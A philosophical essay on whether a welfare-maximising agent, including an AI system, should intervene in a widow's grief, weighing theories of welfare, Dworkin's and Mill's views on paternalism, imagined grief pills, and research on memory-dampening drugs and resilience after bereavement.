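# Should a system that maximises human welfare intervene in grief? Paternalism, happiness and the satisfaction of values

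## The question, the theories of welfare and the meaning of paternalism

A woman is grieving after her husband's death. An agent, either a person or a computer system, can affect her life and aims only to make it go as well as possible. The agent cannot bring her husband back, but it can leave her alone, offer help that she is free to refuse, or change how she feels without asking. Ethicists have long asked which of these it should do, and the doctors, relatives and friends of bereaved people have always had to decide in practice. People now talk to AI systems about their losses too, so developers have to decide how those systems respond.

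Bereavement is the loss of someone by death, and grief is the emotional response to it. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for them, as distinct from how morally good they are or how useful they are to others. A welfare-maximising system is an agent, real or imagined, that chooses whatever it expects to produce the most welfare, according to some theory of welfare.

The system "cannot fix" the widow's situation in the sense that it cannot undo the cause of her unhappiness, though it may be able to change the feeling. If her husband were only missing, finding him would end her distress, give her what she most wants and restore her marriage, and nobody would need a theory of welfare to recommend it. Because he is dead, a drug or a skilful conversation might remove her distress without bringing back her husband or her marriage. Whether that would benefit her depends on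 what welfare is. We would also need evidence that the attempt would succeed, since an intervention can backfire, leaving her worse off than doing nothing by the measure it was meant to improve. Even if it were sure to benefit her, it might be wrong for anyone to impose it on her unasked.

### What is bad about her state

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into three kinds: hedonism, desire (or preference) theories and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard but argues for a broader taxonomy. The three kinds are enough to show the disagreement about grief.

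Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, how bad a pain is depends only on its intensity and duration. For a hedonist, the death harmed the widow only through its effects on her experience, namely her distress and the pleasures she now goes without. If she had never heard of the death and still believed that her husband was alive and content in a distant country, a hedonist would have to say that she had lost only the pleasure of his company. On this view, an intervention that removed her distress without otherwise making her experience worse would be a complete cure for it.

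Many people find hedonism hard to accept, often because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a lifetime of wonderful but simulated experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism that quickly. The best defence it finds for hedonists starts from the "paradox of hedonism": people who chase pleasure directly get less of it than people who lose themselves in activities they value for their own sake. So a hedonist can explain why it is useful for us to believe that other things matter, without granting that they do. The paradox gives even a hedonistic system some reason to be careful with the widow. Much of the pleasure still open to her depends on attachments to particular people, and a treatment that taught her to regard attachments as ways to control her mood could reduce her pleasure more than the grief does.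 But this reason concerns only the treatment's side effects, so it doesn't apply to a treatment that has none.

Preference satisfaction is the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants, whether or not it feels good. Economists favoured it partly because they could infer people's preferences from their choices, whereas pleasure and pain are hard to measure. For a preference theorist the worst thing about the widow's state is that her husband is dead and she wants him alive. No adjustment to her mood touches that. Her distress is bad as well, to the extent that she wants to be rid of it, and here people differ. One widow wants the pain to stop tonight. Another wants to mourn, and would resent anyone who prevented her. (A related aim, value satisfaction, is to realise what people care about, including things other than their own feelings: that a dead husband's friends remember him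 fairly, say.)

A desire theory of welfare needs a rule for which of the widow's desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. Satisfying that desire clearly would not make his life go best, so most theorists look to desires over a whole life. Simply adding up the satisfied ones runs into a case of Parfit's, a free and addictive drug that gives no pleasure, produces a strong craving for itself every morning and causes suffering if the craving goes unmet. Taking it daily would satisfy many desires, yet there seems to be no reason to start. A system able to change the widow's feelings might also be able to change her desires. If it replaced her wish for her husband with a wish for something plentiful, it would increase the number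 of satisfied desires in the same way. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole avoids this result, provided that she has some desire not to become a person who no longer misses him.

A further refinement appeals to informed preference, which is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly. The standard example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those lives are like. A widow in her first month may likewise have no idea what her second year will be like. However, on the informed-desire view as the encyclopedia states it, a person must actually have a desire for its satisfaction to benefit her. If the widow *would* want relief were she fully informed, but does not want it now, relief satisfies no desire of hers. A system that supplies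 it anyway treats relief as good for her whatever she wants, which is inconsistent with a preference theory. To be consistent, the system should inform her and see what she then wants, which may be something odd. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Someone who accepts that this could be the best life for her should also accept that a widow who understands everything about the usual course of grief might do best by mourning for forty years.

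According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or love, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. A list theorist can say that the widow's marriage was one of these goods, and that losing it is bad for her regardless of how the loss feels or what she wishes. Pain can also be on the list of bad things. Unlike other theories, this one allows that grief might have goods of its own, such as a clear grasp of what she has lost, so that removing the grief would also remove those goods. Philosophers dispute whether grief has such goods. Critics usually object that objective-list theories are élitist, because they count things as good for people who neither like nor want them. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or desires it. Others put autonomy on the list, so that an uninvited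 intervention is itself a loss of welfare.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about designing AI to help people flourish, describes these theories and perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising human capacities excellently. It suggests that the theories support one another: virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, achieving them brings satisfaction, and satisfaction brings happiness. This is plausible for much of life but much less so in bereavement. The widow suffers because she had something that anyone would count among the best things in life, and a system that serves one part of her welfare may have to damage another.

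### Interfering with someone for her own good

A theory of welfare does not say what anyone may do to promote it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person could hold a very élitist view of what is good for people and also hold that nobody may ever force it on them. Getting from "this would be good for her" to "so do it" requires a view about paternalism, roughly, interfering with a person without her consent for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's analysis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is more exact. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

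1. Z, or its omission, interferes with the liberty or autonomy of Y;
2. X does so without the consent of Y;
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare (or keep it from falling), or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

The second condition does not require Y to have refused. If she is unaware of what X is doing, she has not consented. The third condition excludes mixed motives. If the widow has small children and has stopped feeding them, someone who steps in for the children's sake is not acting paternalistically towards her.

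Offering the widow help and accepting a refusal fails the first condition, so it is not paternalism. Changing her feelings without asking plainly meets the second and third conditions, but it is less clear whether it meets the first, which Dworkin calls the trickiest. His clear cases of interference include threats of bodily force, lying, and withholding information that the person has a right to have. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man drowns after his car goes off a bridge, and a physician tells his wife that he died instantly, when in fact his death was ghastly. This is a lie, but it is aimed at her mood rather than at any choice of hers, and Dworkin grants that it is hard to say what exactly such lies diminish.

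A system that dimmed her grief while telling her nothing false and closing off no option would be a harder case still. There are two reasons to think it would still interfere. First, grief affects decisions such as whether to sell the house or whom to see, so adjusting her grief also changes those decisions. Second, according to the encyclopedia's discussion of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented, which steer people without forbidding anything), a hidden influence on someone's choices limits her autonomy if she would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop affecting her choices. A widow who would be appalled to discover the treatment meets the first condition. The second may not hold for a drug, which goes on working after she finds out, but that does not make the drug more respectful. *Internal and External Paternalism* avoids some of this difficulty with a broader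 definition, which covers any interference with a person's decision-making and counts indifference to her values alongside lack of consent.

Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary ones. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. In the encyclopedia's version, nobody present can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist will seize him to find out whether he knows the danger, but must release him if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist will sometimes hold him back even then. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) frames the soft view in terms of whether the person chose in a "substantially voluntary way".

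Is a grieving person's refusal of help voluntary in that sense? In *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, Dworkin mentions great fear and depression as temporary states in which people reason badly. He thinks rational people, knowing this about themselves, would agree in advance to some enforced waiting period before a decision as irreversible as suicide. This argument supports delay for the helper as well as the widow, because permanently altering her feelings in the first week would be a far-reaching, irreversible step at the time when she is least able to assess it. It doesn't justify treating grieving people in general as incompetent, since a very sad woman can understand what a treatment does and decline it.

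Consent might also come before or after an intervention. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begged for release, and they were right to ignore him. A wife could leave similar instructions about her own widowhood. Children give no such instructions, and Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom. A widow's later gratitude would be a weaker justification for treating her grief uninvited, because it would be partly a product of the treatment, whereas a grown child assesses her parents with faculties that matured largely on their own. A treatment that removed the widow's attachment to her husband would probably also remove her objection to losing that attachment.

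### Mill's arguments and the reply from human error

Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him, and Dworkin finds two separate arguments for this, the first of which is about knowledge. In *On Liberty*, Mill claims that even an ordinary person can know far more than anyone else about his own feelings and circumstances, and also cares most about the outcome. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may misapply even when true. When they interfere, they probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. A fact about most bereaved people is therefore weaker evidence about the widow than what she can report herself.

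Mill's other argument would hold even if outsiders knew best. He says that people exercise perception, judgement and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers weaken without use. More fundamentally, he holds that a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. On this view, a widow who handles her grief clumsily but in her own way has something she would lack if others managed it perfectly for her.

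Neither argument requires the system to stay away. Mill calls it a great misunderstanding to read his doctrine as selfish indifference. He allows other people to offer advice and encouragement, and even to press them on someone who has not asked, so long as that person remains "the final judge". Mill's position excludes one of the three courses open to the system and recommends another, which is to make the offer.

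Dworkin thinks the appeal to knowledge can establish only a fairly weak presumption against interference. Mill's contemporary James Fitzjames Stephen had already objected that nobody had shown that most adults know their own interests so well. The appeal to choice is stronger, but Dworkin thinks it allows some paternalism, where interfering preserves or enhances a person's ability to consider and carry out her decisions. If grief has left the widow unable to decide anything, easing it might restore the capacity that Mill wanted to protect.

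Psychologists and economists have since strengthened Stephen's complaint by documenting common errors in judgment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists several in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*: people give too much weight to the present, stick with the status quo, are too optimistic, overlook what is not in front of them and rely on rules of thumb that systematically mislead them. Some writers, including the philosopher Sarah Conly, conclude that bans and mandates are justified whenever they do more good than harm. Sunstein mostly prefers warnings, reminders and well-chosen defaults, which leave people free to do otherwise. He wants to judge these measures by whether they make people better off by their own standards. Opponents of both approaches reply that planners make mistakes too, that people learn from their own mistakes, and that an apparent error may be a preference the observer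 has failed to understand.

That last reply is especially strong for grief. Sunstein's examples include pensions, seat belts and food, where most people agree on the goal but make mistakes about the means. A widow who declines relief may be misjudging how long the pain will last, a factual error that information could correct, or she may want to mourn. In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects only mistakes about means, from strong paternalism, which will also overrule someone's ends. Documented biases support weak paternalism much better than strong paternalism.

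AI makes the argument from knowledge less secure. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, notes that Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice on epistemic grounds, and suggests that AI "choice engines" could make up for people's missing information and biases while preserving their autonomy. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* points out that if people should be free because they know best, that reason for freedom weakens as machines improve, and is gone once a machine knows better than they do. If a system really can predict the widow's feelings a year ahead, any protection she has against it must come from the value of choosing for herself.

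### When declining to help is paternalistic

Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions as well as actions. Suppose the widow asks for something to dull the pain so that she can sleep, and the system could provide it safely but refuses because it judges that mourning will be good for her. It refuses without her consent and solely for her own good. If the refusal also frustrates a decision that was hers to make, it meets the first condition and is paternalistic, just as a secret treatment would be. Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on its motive. Refusing because the drug is dangerous to her would still be paternalistic, though perhaps justified, but refusing because the law forbids the sale or because nobody present knows how to treat her would not be.

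Asking people what they want can also be paternalistic if they are required to answer. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Sunstein (2017) observes that people often do not want to choose, and that institutions which insist on a choice override that wish. He regards respecting a preference not to choose as the opposite of paternalism. A new widow, for example, may want her sister to deal with a menu of support options instead of working through it herself.

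So a designer cannot avoid the problem by building a system that holds back. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train language models for users' long-run well-being, says that many assistants now treat autonomy as following the prompt, complying unless a safety rule intervenes and avoiding unsolicited advice. The paper accepts that heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance, but objects that in emotional support a response can shape what the user believes, decides and relies on after the conversation ends. It leaves open how an assistant can guide without becoming paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* proposes "scaffolded autonomy", a relationship in which the helper is active but the client keeps the final choice. This is close to Mill's offer of advice. It works for a widow who can respond to an offer, but does not settle what to do about one who cannot.

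### An example with invented numbers

The following figures are made up, and serve only to show how the considerations interact. Left alone, the widow's grief will cost her 60 units of distress. An intervention cuts this to 30 with probability *p*, and otherwise backfires and doubles it to 120. Acting therefore saves 30 units with probability *p* and adds 60 with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain over leaving her alone is

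30*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 90*p* − 60,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A treatment that succeeds six times in ten does more harm than good on these figures, because a failure costs twice what a success saves.

The calculation so far counts only distress, as a hedonist would. Suppose the widow also wishes not to be managed, and that frustrating this wish counts as a loss of 20 whether or not the treatment works. The expected gain falls to 90*p* − 80 and the threshold rises to 8/9. Suppose too that success destroys something worth 10 on an objective list, perhaps part of her attachment to her husband. A success is then worth only 20 before subtracting the loss from frustrating her wish, and the expected gain is 80*p* − 80, which is zero if the treatment is certain to work and negative otherwise. If she consents, her wish is no longer frustrated, so the expected gain is 80*p*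 − 60 and the threshold is 3/4.

| What counts | Expected gain from acting | Acting pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Distress only | 90*p* − 60 | *p* > 2/3 |
| Distress, and her wish not to be managed (20) | 90*p* − 80 | *p* > 8/9 |
| The same, and a good that success destroys (10) | 80*p* − 80 | never |
| Distress and the destroyed good, with her consent | 80*p* − 60 | *p* > 3/4 |
| The same, when she has asked for help and refusing frustrates a wish worth 20 | 80*p* − 40 | *p* > 1/2 |

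The "never" in the third row would hold even without any risk of backfire, because a guaranteed success saves 30 units of distress but brings losses of 10 and 20, for a net gain of zero. On these numbers, no improvement in the treatment would justify using it on her without asking, but asking her first might. That fits the two limits Dworkin proposes for paternalistic laws: those who want to interfere carry a heavy burden of proof about harms and probabilities, and they must use the least restrictive means available, even at considerable expense.

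The example assumes that *p* is known, although for any particular widow it is a guess. It sets the welfare loss from untreated grief at 60, but the loss would be smaller, and treatment would prevent less distress, if she would soon have recovered unaided. It allows only two outcomes, and the system maximises only the average, so a small chance of disaster gets no extra weight. The example also subtracts the 20 even if she never finds out about the treatment, which a preference theorist will accept but a hedonist will not.

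Above all, it assumes that the three kinds of value can be added, although they come from rival theories. A strict hedonist puts the second and third kinds at zero, and a strict preference theorist counts distress only to the extent that the widow wants to avoid it. Adding them makes sense for someone who holds a mixed list of goods, or who is unsure which theory is right and hedges between them, but either person would need to justify the exchange rates. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, a formal account of how AI systems can benefit people, object to this step in general. They argue that representing a person's well-being as a single utility function assumes that every aspect of her life fits on one scale and that trading any part of it against any other is unobjectionable. A Kantian, who thinks that one must always respect another person's rational agency, would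 refuse to count the widow's lack of consent as a loss of 20, or of any other size. For the Kantian, her refusal settles the matter whatever the value of *p*.

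## A pill that would remove the pain of grief

Suppose a treatment for grief always works and never backfires. We would still have to settle whether the pain is worth anything to the person who feels it, and whether anyone may take it away without asking her. Writers have imagined such treatments since antiquity.

### Helen's drug

In book 4 of Homer's *Odyssey*, Telemachus and Peisistratus arrive in Sparta. Telemachus's father, Odysseus, has not come home from the Trojan War, and Peisistratus has lost a brother. Their host, Menelaus, talks about how much he misses Odysseus, and everyone weeps. Peisistratus says that nobody should be blamed for weeping over the dead, but that he takes no joy in doing it at supper. Menelaus agrees and suggests that they stop crying, eat, and leave further stories until the morning.

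Then his wife Helen puts a drug into the wine they are drinking. Anyone who swallows it will not cry that day, even if his parents die or he watches men kill his brother or son. Helen has the wine poured and tells the company to enjoy the feast and the talk, but Homer does not describe her telling them about the drug.

Helen's guests choose to drink without knowing a fact about the wine that they have a right to know, which is enough to count as interference on Dworkin's definition of paternalism. They have not consented either. They agreed to stop weeping, so Helen is pursuing an aim they share, but a man who decides to hold back his tears over dinner has not agreed to watch his son's murder without weeping. Helen also cannot claim to be a soft paternalist, since she is the reason her guests' choice is uninformed.

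Helen's motive is less clear. An essay in Dickinson College Commentaries observes that the drug makes the diners a willing audience for her story about meeting Odysseus in disguise at Troy, which she tells just after Menelaus has postponed such talk. If she wanted an audience as well as to spare her guests grief, she was not acting only for their good. Her act would then fall outside Dworkin's definition of paternalism, but that would hardly make it more acceptable.

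The drug's effect lasts a day. The definition doesn't mention duration, so a one-day drug can be as paternalistic as a permanent one, but much less is at stake. The next morning Telemachus begs Menelaus not to comfort him out of pity and to tell him the truth about his father, however sad. The drug stopped his tears for one evening but didn't stop him from asking. A permanent version might have left him less interested in the answer. Even a one-day drug can do harm, though, if something happens that day that warrants horror.

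### Menand's version

Menand (2010) set up the modern version of the case in *Head Case*, a *New Yorker* essay on psychiatry. His pill relieves the physical pain of bereavement, such as sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite, without diluting love for the dead person or memory of them. He assumes that bereavement "naturally" subsides after six months, so the pill only lets someone feel today as she would by then anyway. No such pill exists, although doctors have tested antidepressants on grieving patients.

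The six-month assumption removes one objection, that nobody should want to become the kind of person who can lose a husband and feel all right, because the widow will become that person whether or not she takes the pill. By taking it, she gives up only the experience of the months in between. (The philosopher Dan Moller finds even ordinary quick recovery troubling.)

For a hedonist, those months of distress are simply bad, and the earliest are the worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her distress begins 8 points above the level where it will settle and falls to that level in a straight line over six months. Taking the pill on the first day prevents ½ × 6 × 8 = 24 point-months of distress. Taking it after one month prevents about 17, and after three months, 6. Giving her a month to think it over would therefore lose nearly a third of the benefit, and she is probably least able to think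 during that month.

Menand guessed that most people would refuse, and offered some possible reasons. The psychiatrist Gerald Klerman used the phrase "pharmacological Calvinism" for the view that shortcuts to happiness are sinful and that happiness counts only if one has worked for it. Menand doubts this justification. We admire people who master their fears, but we don't think less of people who were born fearless, and he asks why everyone else should have to work for a state that the lucky enjoy without effort. Nor can the objection be to managing emotions as such, since people do that almost every day, for example by taking a hot bath to relax, as Kahane (2011) points out in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*.

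Menand's other suggestions are harder to dismiss. People may believe that grieving helps them in some way, or they may not want to be someone who feels no profound sorrow when a person they love dies. If grieving helps people to recover, Menand's stipulation that they end up in the same place implies that the pill would also help them recover. No improvement to the pill would remove the second reason, which is about the kind of person they want to be.

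### Whether the pain itself matters

Roger Crisp, a philosopher who has defended hedonism, discusses Helen's drug in Practical Ethics' *Good Grief?*. He imagines a medicine stronger than Menand's, one that permanently removes any tendency to grief and has no damaging side effects. For adults, Crisp doubts the common defence that suffering teaches something or makes pleasure stand out by contrast, because nearly all of them have already suffered a good deal and can remember it.

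A better objection is that being unmoved by the thought of his father's death would undermine the depth of Telemachus's relationship with him. Crisp replies that the medicine might take away only the unpleasant feeling. Telemachus could still think fondly of his father's courage and kindness, judge that his death would be terrible, and badly want to find him. Homer's scene partly fits this reading. After the drugged wine is served, Telemachus calls a story of his father's bravery all the more grievous because bravery did not save him.

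One commenter on the post, Marco Antônio Oliveira de Azevedo, objected that grief matters mainly as a reaction to reality, and that eliminating it would disturb our sense of what is real. Crisp replied by asking which aspect of reality he would miss if he could no longer grieve. He would still know that the person had died, that he had loved them and that the loss was bad. Crisp could think only of "the appropriateness of grieving", and he was not convinced that such a property exists.

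An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, whether or not feeling it does any good. A defender of grief who accepts this can grant that the man who takes Crisp's medicine knows everything the mourner knows. On this view, he fails to respond to what he knows as it merits, much as a person might recognise a great kindness and feel no gratitude. Crisp can still deny that deaths merit any such response. But then the argument is about whether any emotion can be fitting, and the hedonist has to give up fitting gratitude and fitting joy along with fitting grief.

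Crisp stops short of recommending the medicine because people enjoy grieving over fictional events, including many of Homer's, and he doubts that anyone will soon make a drug that removes real grief but leaves fictional grief intact. One reader replied that people may enjoy the whole experience of a sad film and merely put up with the grief in it. Another worried that without the capacity for grief we would not really understand other people's suffering. Crisp thought that other kinds of pain, and the memory of past grief, might be enough for empathy. That is plausible for someone who first takes the medicine at fifty, but less so for someone who has taken it since childhood.

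Sean Greenberg (2010), replying to a question about Menand's essay on the website AskPhilosophers, said that he would take the pill without hesitation. He had tried the case on friends and family and found most of them disinclined to take it, so he asked them how the pain of grief differs from the pain of a headache. His argument is a dilemma:

1. Suppose that an emotion is just a feeling. Then grief is a pain, and anyone willing to take aspirin for a headache should be willing to take Menand's pill.
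2. Suppose instead that an emotion consists essentially in thoughts, as fear of a lion depends on thinking that the lion is dangerous. Then the pill leaves the grief itself untouched, because the thoughts of the lost person remain. It removes only some sensations that happen to accompany those thoughts in human beings.

Greenberg argues that thoughts are also what we value in emotions, using the example of telling a friend about an injustice done to us. We want the friend to be angry, but we would not be satisfied if an angry feeling just came over him. We want him to think certain things about what was done to us.

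The example shows that the feeling isn't enough without the thought, but Greenberg needs it to show that the thought is enough without the feeling. A friend who calmly agreed that we had suffered a serious injustice, and then changed the subject, would disappoint us. Greenberg mentions an intermediate theory on which emotions are "felt thoughts", and that theory explains the disappointment better than either side of his dilemma. It also explains why aspirin seems different, because a headache isn't about anything and removing it leaves no thought without its feeling.

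On the same website, Jennifer Church raises two objections to the argument. First, even if thoughts determine which emotion we are having, people could value the painful feelings for other reasons. The feelings might remind us of our humanness, make us spend longer on important thoughts, or strengthen us for other kinds of pain. Second, she rejects the claim that thoughts make an emotion what it is. She sees emotions as internalised actions, ways of holding on to and working through impulses that we cannot or should not act on at once. Grief keeps longing alive as well as fond thoughts, and she argues that without the feeling we lose a crucial bond between thought and action.

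Church's reply raises a problem for Menand's description of the pill, which mentions sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite but not longing. A pill that left the widow's longing for her husband would leave much of her pain, but it is hard to believe that a pill could remove the longing without diluting her love. So a drug may be unable, even in principle, to isolate "the pain without the love". A more limited pill, which let her sleep and eat while she missed him as much as ever, would avoid this objection, and Church gives little reason to refuse it. Church's point about action is also weaker for the widow than for Telemachus, who has a father to look for.

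### Willing, unwilling and unknowing takers

The theories of welfare agree about less than one might expect even when the pill is certain to work.

| Theory | She takes it willingly | She refuses and someone forces it on her | Someone gives it to her secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good for her | Good for her if the relief exceeds the distress of being forced | As good as taking it willingly, unless she finds out |
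| Preference satisfaction | Good for her, though her wish that he were alive stays unmet | Bad for her, if her refusal reflects what she wants on the whole | Depends on what she wants; bad if she wants to mourn or to decide for herself, even if she never finds out |
| Objective-list theory | Relief is a gain; there is a loss if grieving is itself a good | The same, with a loss of autonomy if that is on the list | The same again, with a loss of knowledge about her own life |

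Hedonism gives the most uncomfortable result, because it ranks the secret dose above the forced one. A hedonist can object that the secret might be discovered, and that dinner parties would suffer if people began to suspect the wine was drugged. These concerns are real, but they give a hedonistic system a reason to be careful about secrecy rather than to ask for consent.

A widow who takes the pill unknowingly cannot explain to herself, as one who took it knowingly could, why she is sleeping well in the second week, and she may conclude that she did not love her husband very much. That false belief is bad for her on most objective-list theories of welfare. It may also make her miserable, in which case a hedonist has to count it as a harm too.

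It is also harder to justify overriding her refusal than most refusals of treatment. A soft paternalist may intervene if she is ill informed, and a new widow often cannot foresee how she will feel in six months. But as part of Menand's offer, she is told that the pain will end by itself and that the pill would end it today. If she understands this and still refuses, she has made no factual mistake, so only a hard paternalist would override her.

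### What people say they want

Menand's estimate that most people would refuse the pill is a guess, and Greenberg's friends and family are not a representative sample. The nearest thing to a survey on this question is a study of attitudes to drugs that dampen traumatic memories. *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country* (Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2011) asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, either as a soldier on a peacekeeping mission or as a restaurant manager walking home from work, and to say whether they should receive such a drug and whether they would want to take it. Overall, participants opposed the drug. Americans who imagined being the soldier favoured access to it more than those who imagined being the manager.

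This fits Menand's guess only loosely. The participants were imagining an assault, and people do not always predict well what they will want in a crisis. The drug would also have tempered their memory of the event, whereas Menand's pill leaves memory alone. Someone could consistently refuse the drug because she wants to remember, yet accept the pill.

In a larger study, *The secret to happiness*, Maya Tamir and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,324 people in eight countries about the emotions they felt, the emotions they wanted to feel, and their well-being and depressive symptoms. Participants who more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel were happier, whether those emotions were pleasant, like love, or unpleasant, like hatred. This was true even of people who wanted to feel pleasant emotions less, or unpleasant emotions more, than they did.

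If the finding extended to grief, a widow who wanted to mourn might be more satisfied with her life mourning than not, and the pill could leave her worse off by her own report. There are several reasons for caution:

- The unpleasant emotions in the study were of one kind, which included hatred, hostility and anger, according to the American Psychological Association (2017). The researchers did not measure sadness or grief.
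- Tamir herself said that further research would have to test whether feeling desired emotions makes people happier or merely goes along with it. The causation could run the other way, since people who are satisfied with life may be more content with whatever they feel.
- The participants were college students, as the website Thrive Global reported, and most students have not lost a spouse.
- The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, excludes the study on the ground that it used no valid measure of happiness.

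In another study, *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or feelings that do good?*, Tamir and Ford found that people who generally wanted more happiness and less anger had greater well-being, but that preferences had to be considered differently in particular contexts, such as confrontations, where anger might be useful. Generally wanting unpleasant feelings is evidently different from wanting a particular feeling on a particular occasion. The widow's wish to mourn her husband is of the second kind, and neither study covered anything like it.

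### Drugs that blunt memories

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the United States government, considered real drugs as well as imaginary ones. Its main example was propranolol, which blocks the action of the stress hormones that normally strengthen memories of emotional events. The report describes an experiment in which Larry Cahill and his colleagues gave participants propranolol or a placebo an hour before showing them slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. People on propranolol found the tragic story sad at the time, but two weeks later they showed none of the extra recall that a tragic story normally produces.

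Roger Pitman and colleagues then started emergency-room patients on propranolol within six hours of a trauma, usually a car accident, and continued it for ten days. After a month these patients had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than patients on a placebo. By three months the two groups had similar symptoms, but the propranolol group still had weaker physiological reactions to imagery of the event. The Council rightly called the study very preliminary.

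These drugs do not fit Menand's description, because he stipulates that memory survives undiluted, whereas propranolol works by reducing how much emotion strengthens memory. It also has to be taken within hours, before anyone can tell who will develop a disorder and who would have coped unaided. Some people who take it will therefore alter their memories unnecessarily.

The Council's deeper worry was about truth. It argued that our opinions about an event depend partly on the feelings it evokes when we remember it, so blunting the feeling may change the opinion. It imagined a man who witnesses a murder, takes the drug, and afterwards says, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." It added that witnesses to atrocities preserve something for everyone else, although nobody should force them to suffer for the public's benefit. It also wondered whether people who become numb to sorrow would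 become numb to joy. Lawler (2004), writing in *The New Atlantis*, thought the Council's main fear in the chapter was that people would live in relative contentment, unmoved by love, grief or death.

The Council discussed Augustine, who struggled to hold back his tears when his mother died and was then sad about being sad. It judged his sadness fitting, whereas cold indifference would have made us doubt his humanity and endless hysterical sorrow would have seemed excessive. It then asked whether he should have accepted a mood-brightening drug that let him mourn with less misery. The example is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that whether grief is fitting settles whether it should be relieved, because Augustine's grief was fitting and he still wanted less of it.

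*Therapeutic Forgetting*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber's 2006 response to the Council, points out that such drugs might help victims of terrorism, assault and natural disasters who might otherwise suffer for many years. Their situation weakens the argument from truth. A woman who relives a car crash every night for ten years does not understand the crash better than someone who remembers it calmly. If too little feeling can distort a person's view of an event, so can too much, and a drug that reduced her terror might help her see the crash more accurately. The Council accepted much of this. It expected the new drugs to greatly help people with debilitating memories, and it objected mainly to their use by everyone else.

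The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Both welcome relief for reactions far out of proportion to their cause, and both have some reason to hesitate when the reaction is proportionate. Menand's widow is a hard case because her grief is both severe and proportionate.

Doctors already treat conditions near this boundary. In *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated*, Wilkinson describes a therapy in which patients take propranolol an hour before deliberately recalling a painful event. Some clinicians have used it for romantic betrayal as well as trauma. One woman's pain over her husband's infidelity, which she compared to a monster clawing out her heart, had not eased after more than a year. After three sessions, it had faded into the background. Wilkinson calls the evidence for the therapy somewhat mixed and argues for limits on its use. A specialist in newborn intensive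 care, he looks after parents whose babies have died and writes that he often wishes he had something to relieve their grief.

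## Bereaved people who recover within months

Many bereaved people would have little need for a drug against grief, because their distress lifts within a few months without treatment. Their experience shows what it is like to grieve only briefly, so we can ask whether they have missed anything. If they have just been lucky, it is hard to see what others would lose by taking a drug that only sped up recovery.

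### How many recover

Resilience is a return to ordinary mood and functioning within a few months of a loss. Much of the evidence for it comes from the psychologist George Bonanno. When a study begins after a death, it is hard to tell whether the death made people miserable or they were miserable already. Prospective studies avoid this problem by starting while both spouses are alive. *Grief and Recovery* (Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder, 2017) describes one such project, Changing Lives of Older Couples. Researchers interviewed roughly 1,500 married people and followed them for nearly ten years. When a participant died, the researchers interviewed the surviving spouse at regular intervals.

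According to Schönherr's *Two problems of fitting grief*, around half of bereaved people are resilient, and they are often back at their earlier level of well-being after only four months, with no sign of depression or post-traumatic stress. Bonanno reports that their marriages were much like anybody else's, so poor marriages do not seem to explain their resilience. Other bereaved people respond differently. Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, reports that about one in ten becomes dramatically happier after the death. A large proportion of those who are deeply unhappy several months afterwards were deeply unhappy beforehand, so the death may not have caused their distress. But the loss completely devastates many people, and some never recover.

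"Around half" is best treated as a rough figure, because the number of people who count as resilient depends on where researchers draw the line between ordinary and disturbed functioning. Some of the supporting studies also compare only averages, which can hide a badly affected minority. Moller cites one that found that widowed people had more symptoms of depression than a control group only at two months. If bereavement raises the depression scores of one widow in ten by 10 points and leaves the others unchanged, the group's average rises by 1 point, which a small study could easily miss.

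The studies also rely mostly on self-reports. Moller thinks this exaggerates grief, because mourners know that others expect them to be distressed, and people who display more grief are rated as more likeable. The philosopher Aaron Smuts has the opposite worry, that simple surveys record people as active and happy and overlook that someone can grieve without being hopelessly depressed (quoted by Tillman, 2025, in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*). Moller's own summary gives Smuts some support, since it mentions people who report grieving for a long time although their grieving has little connection with their measured happiness.

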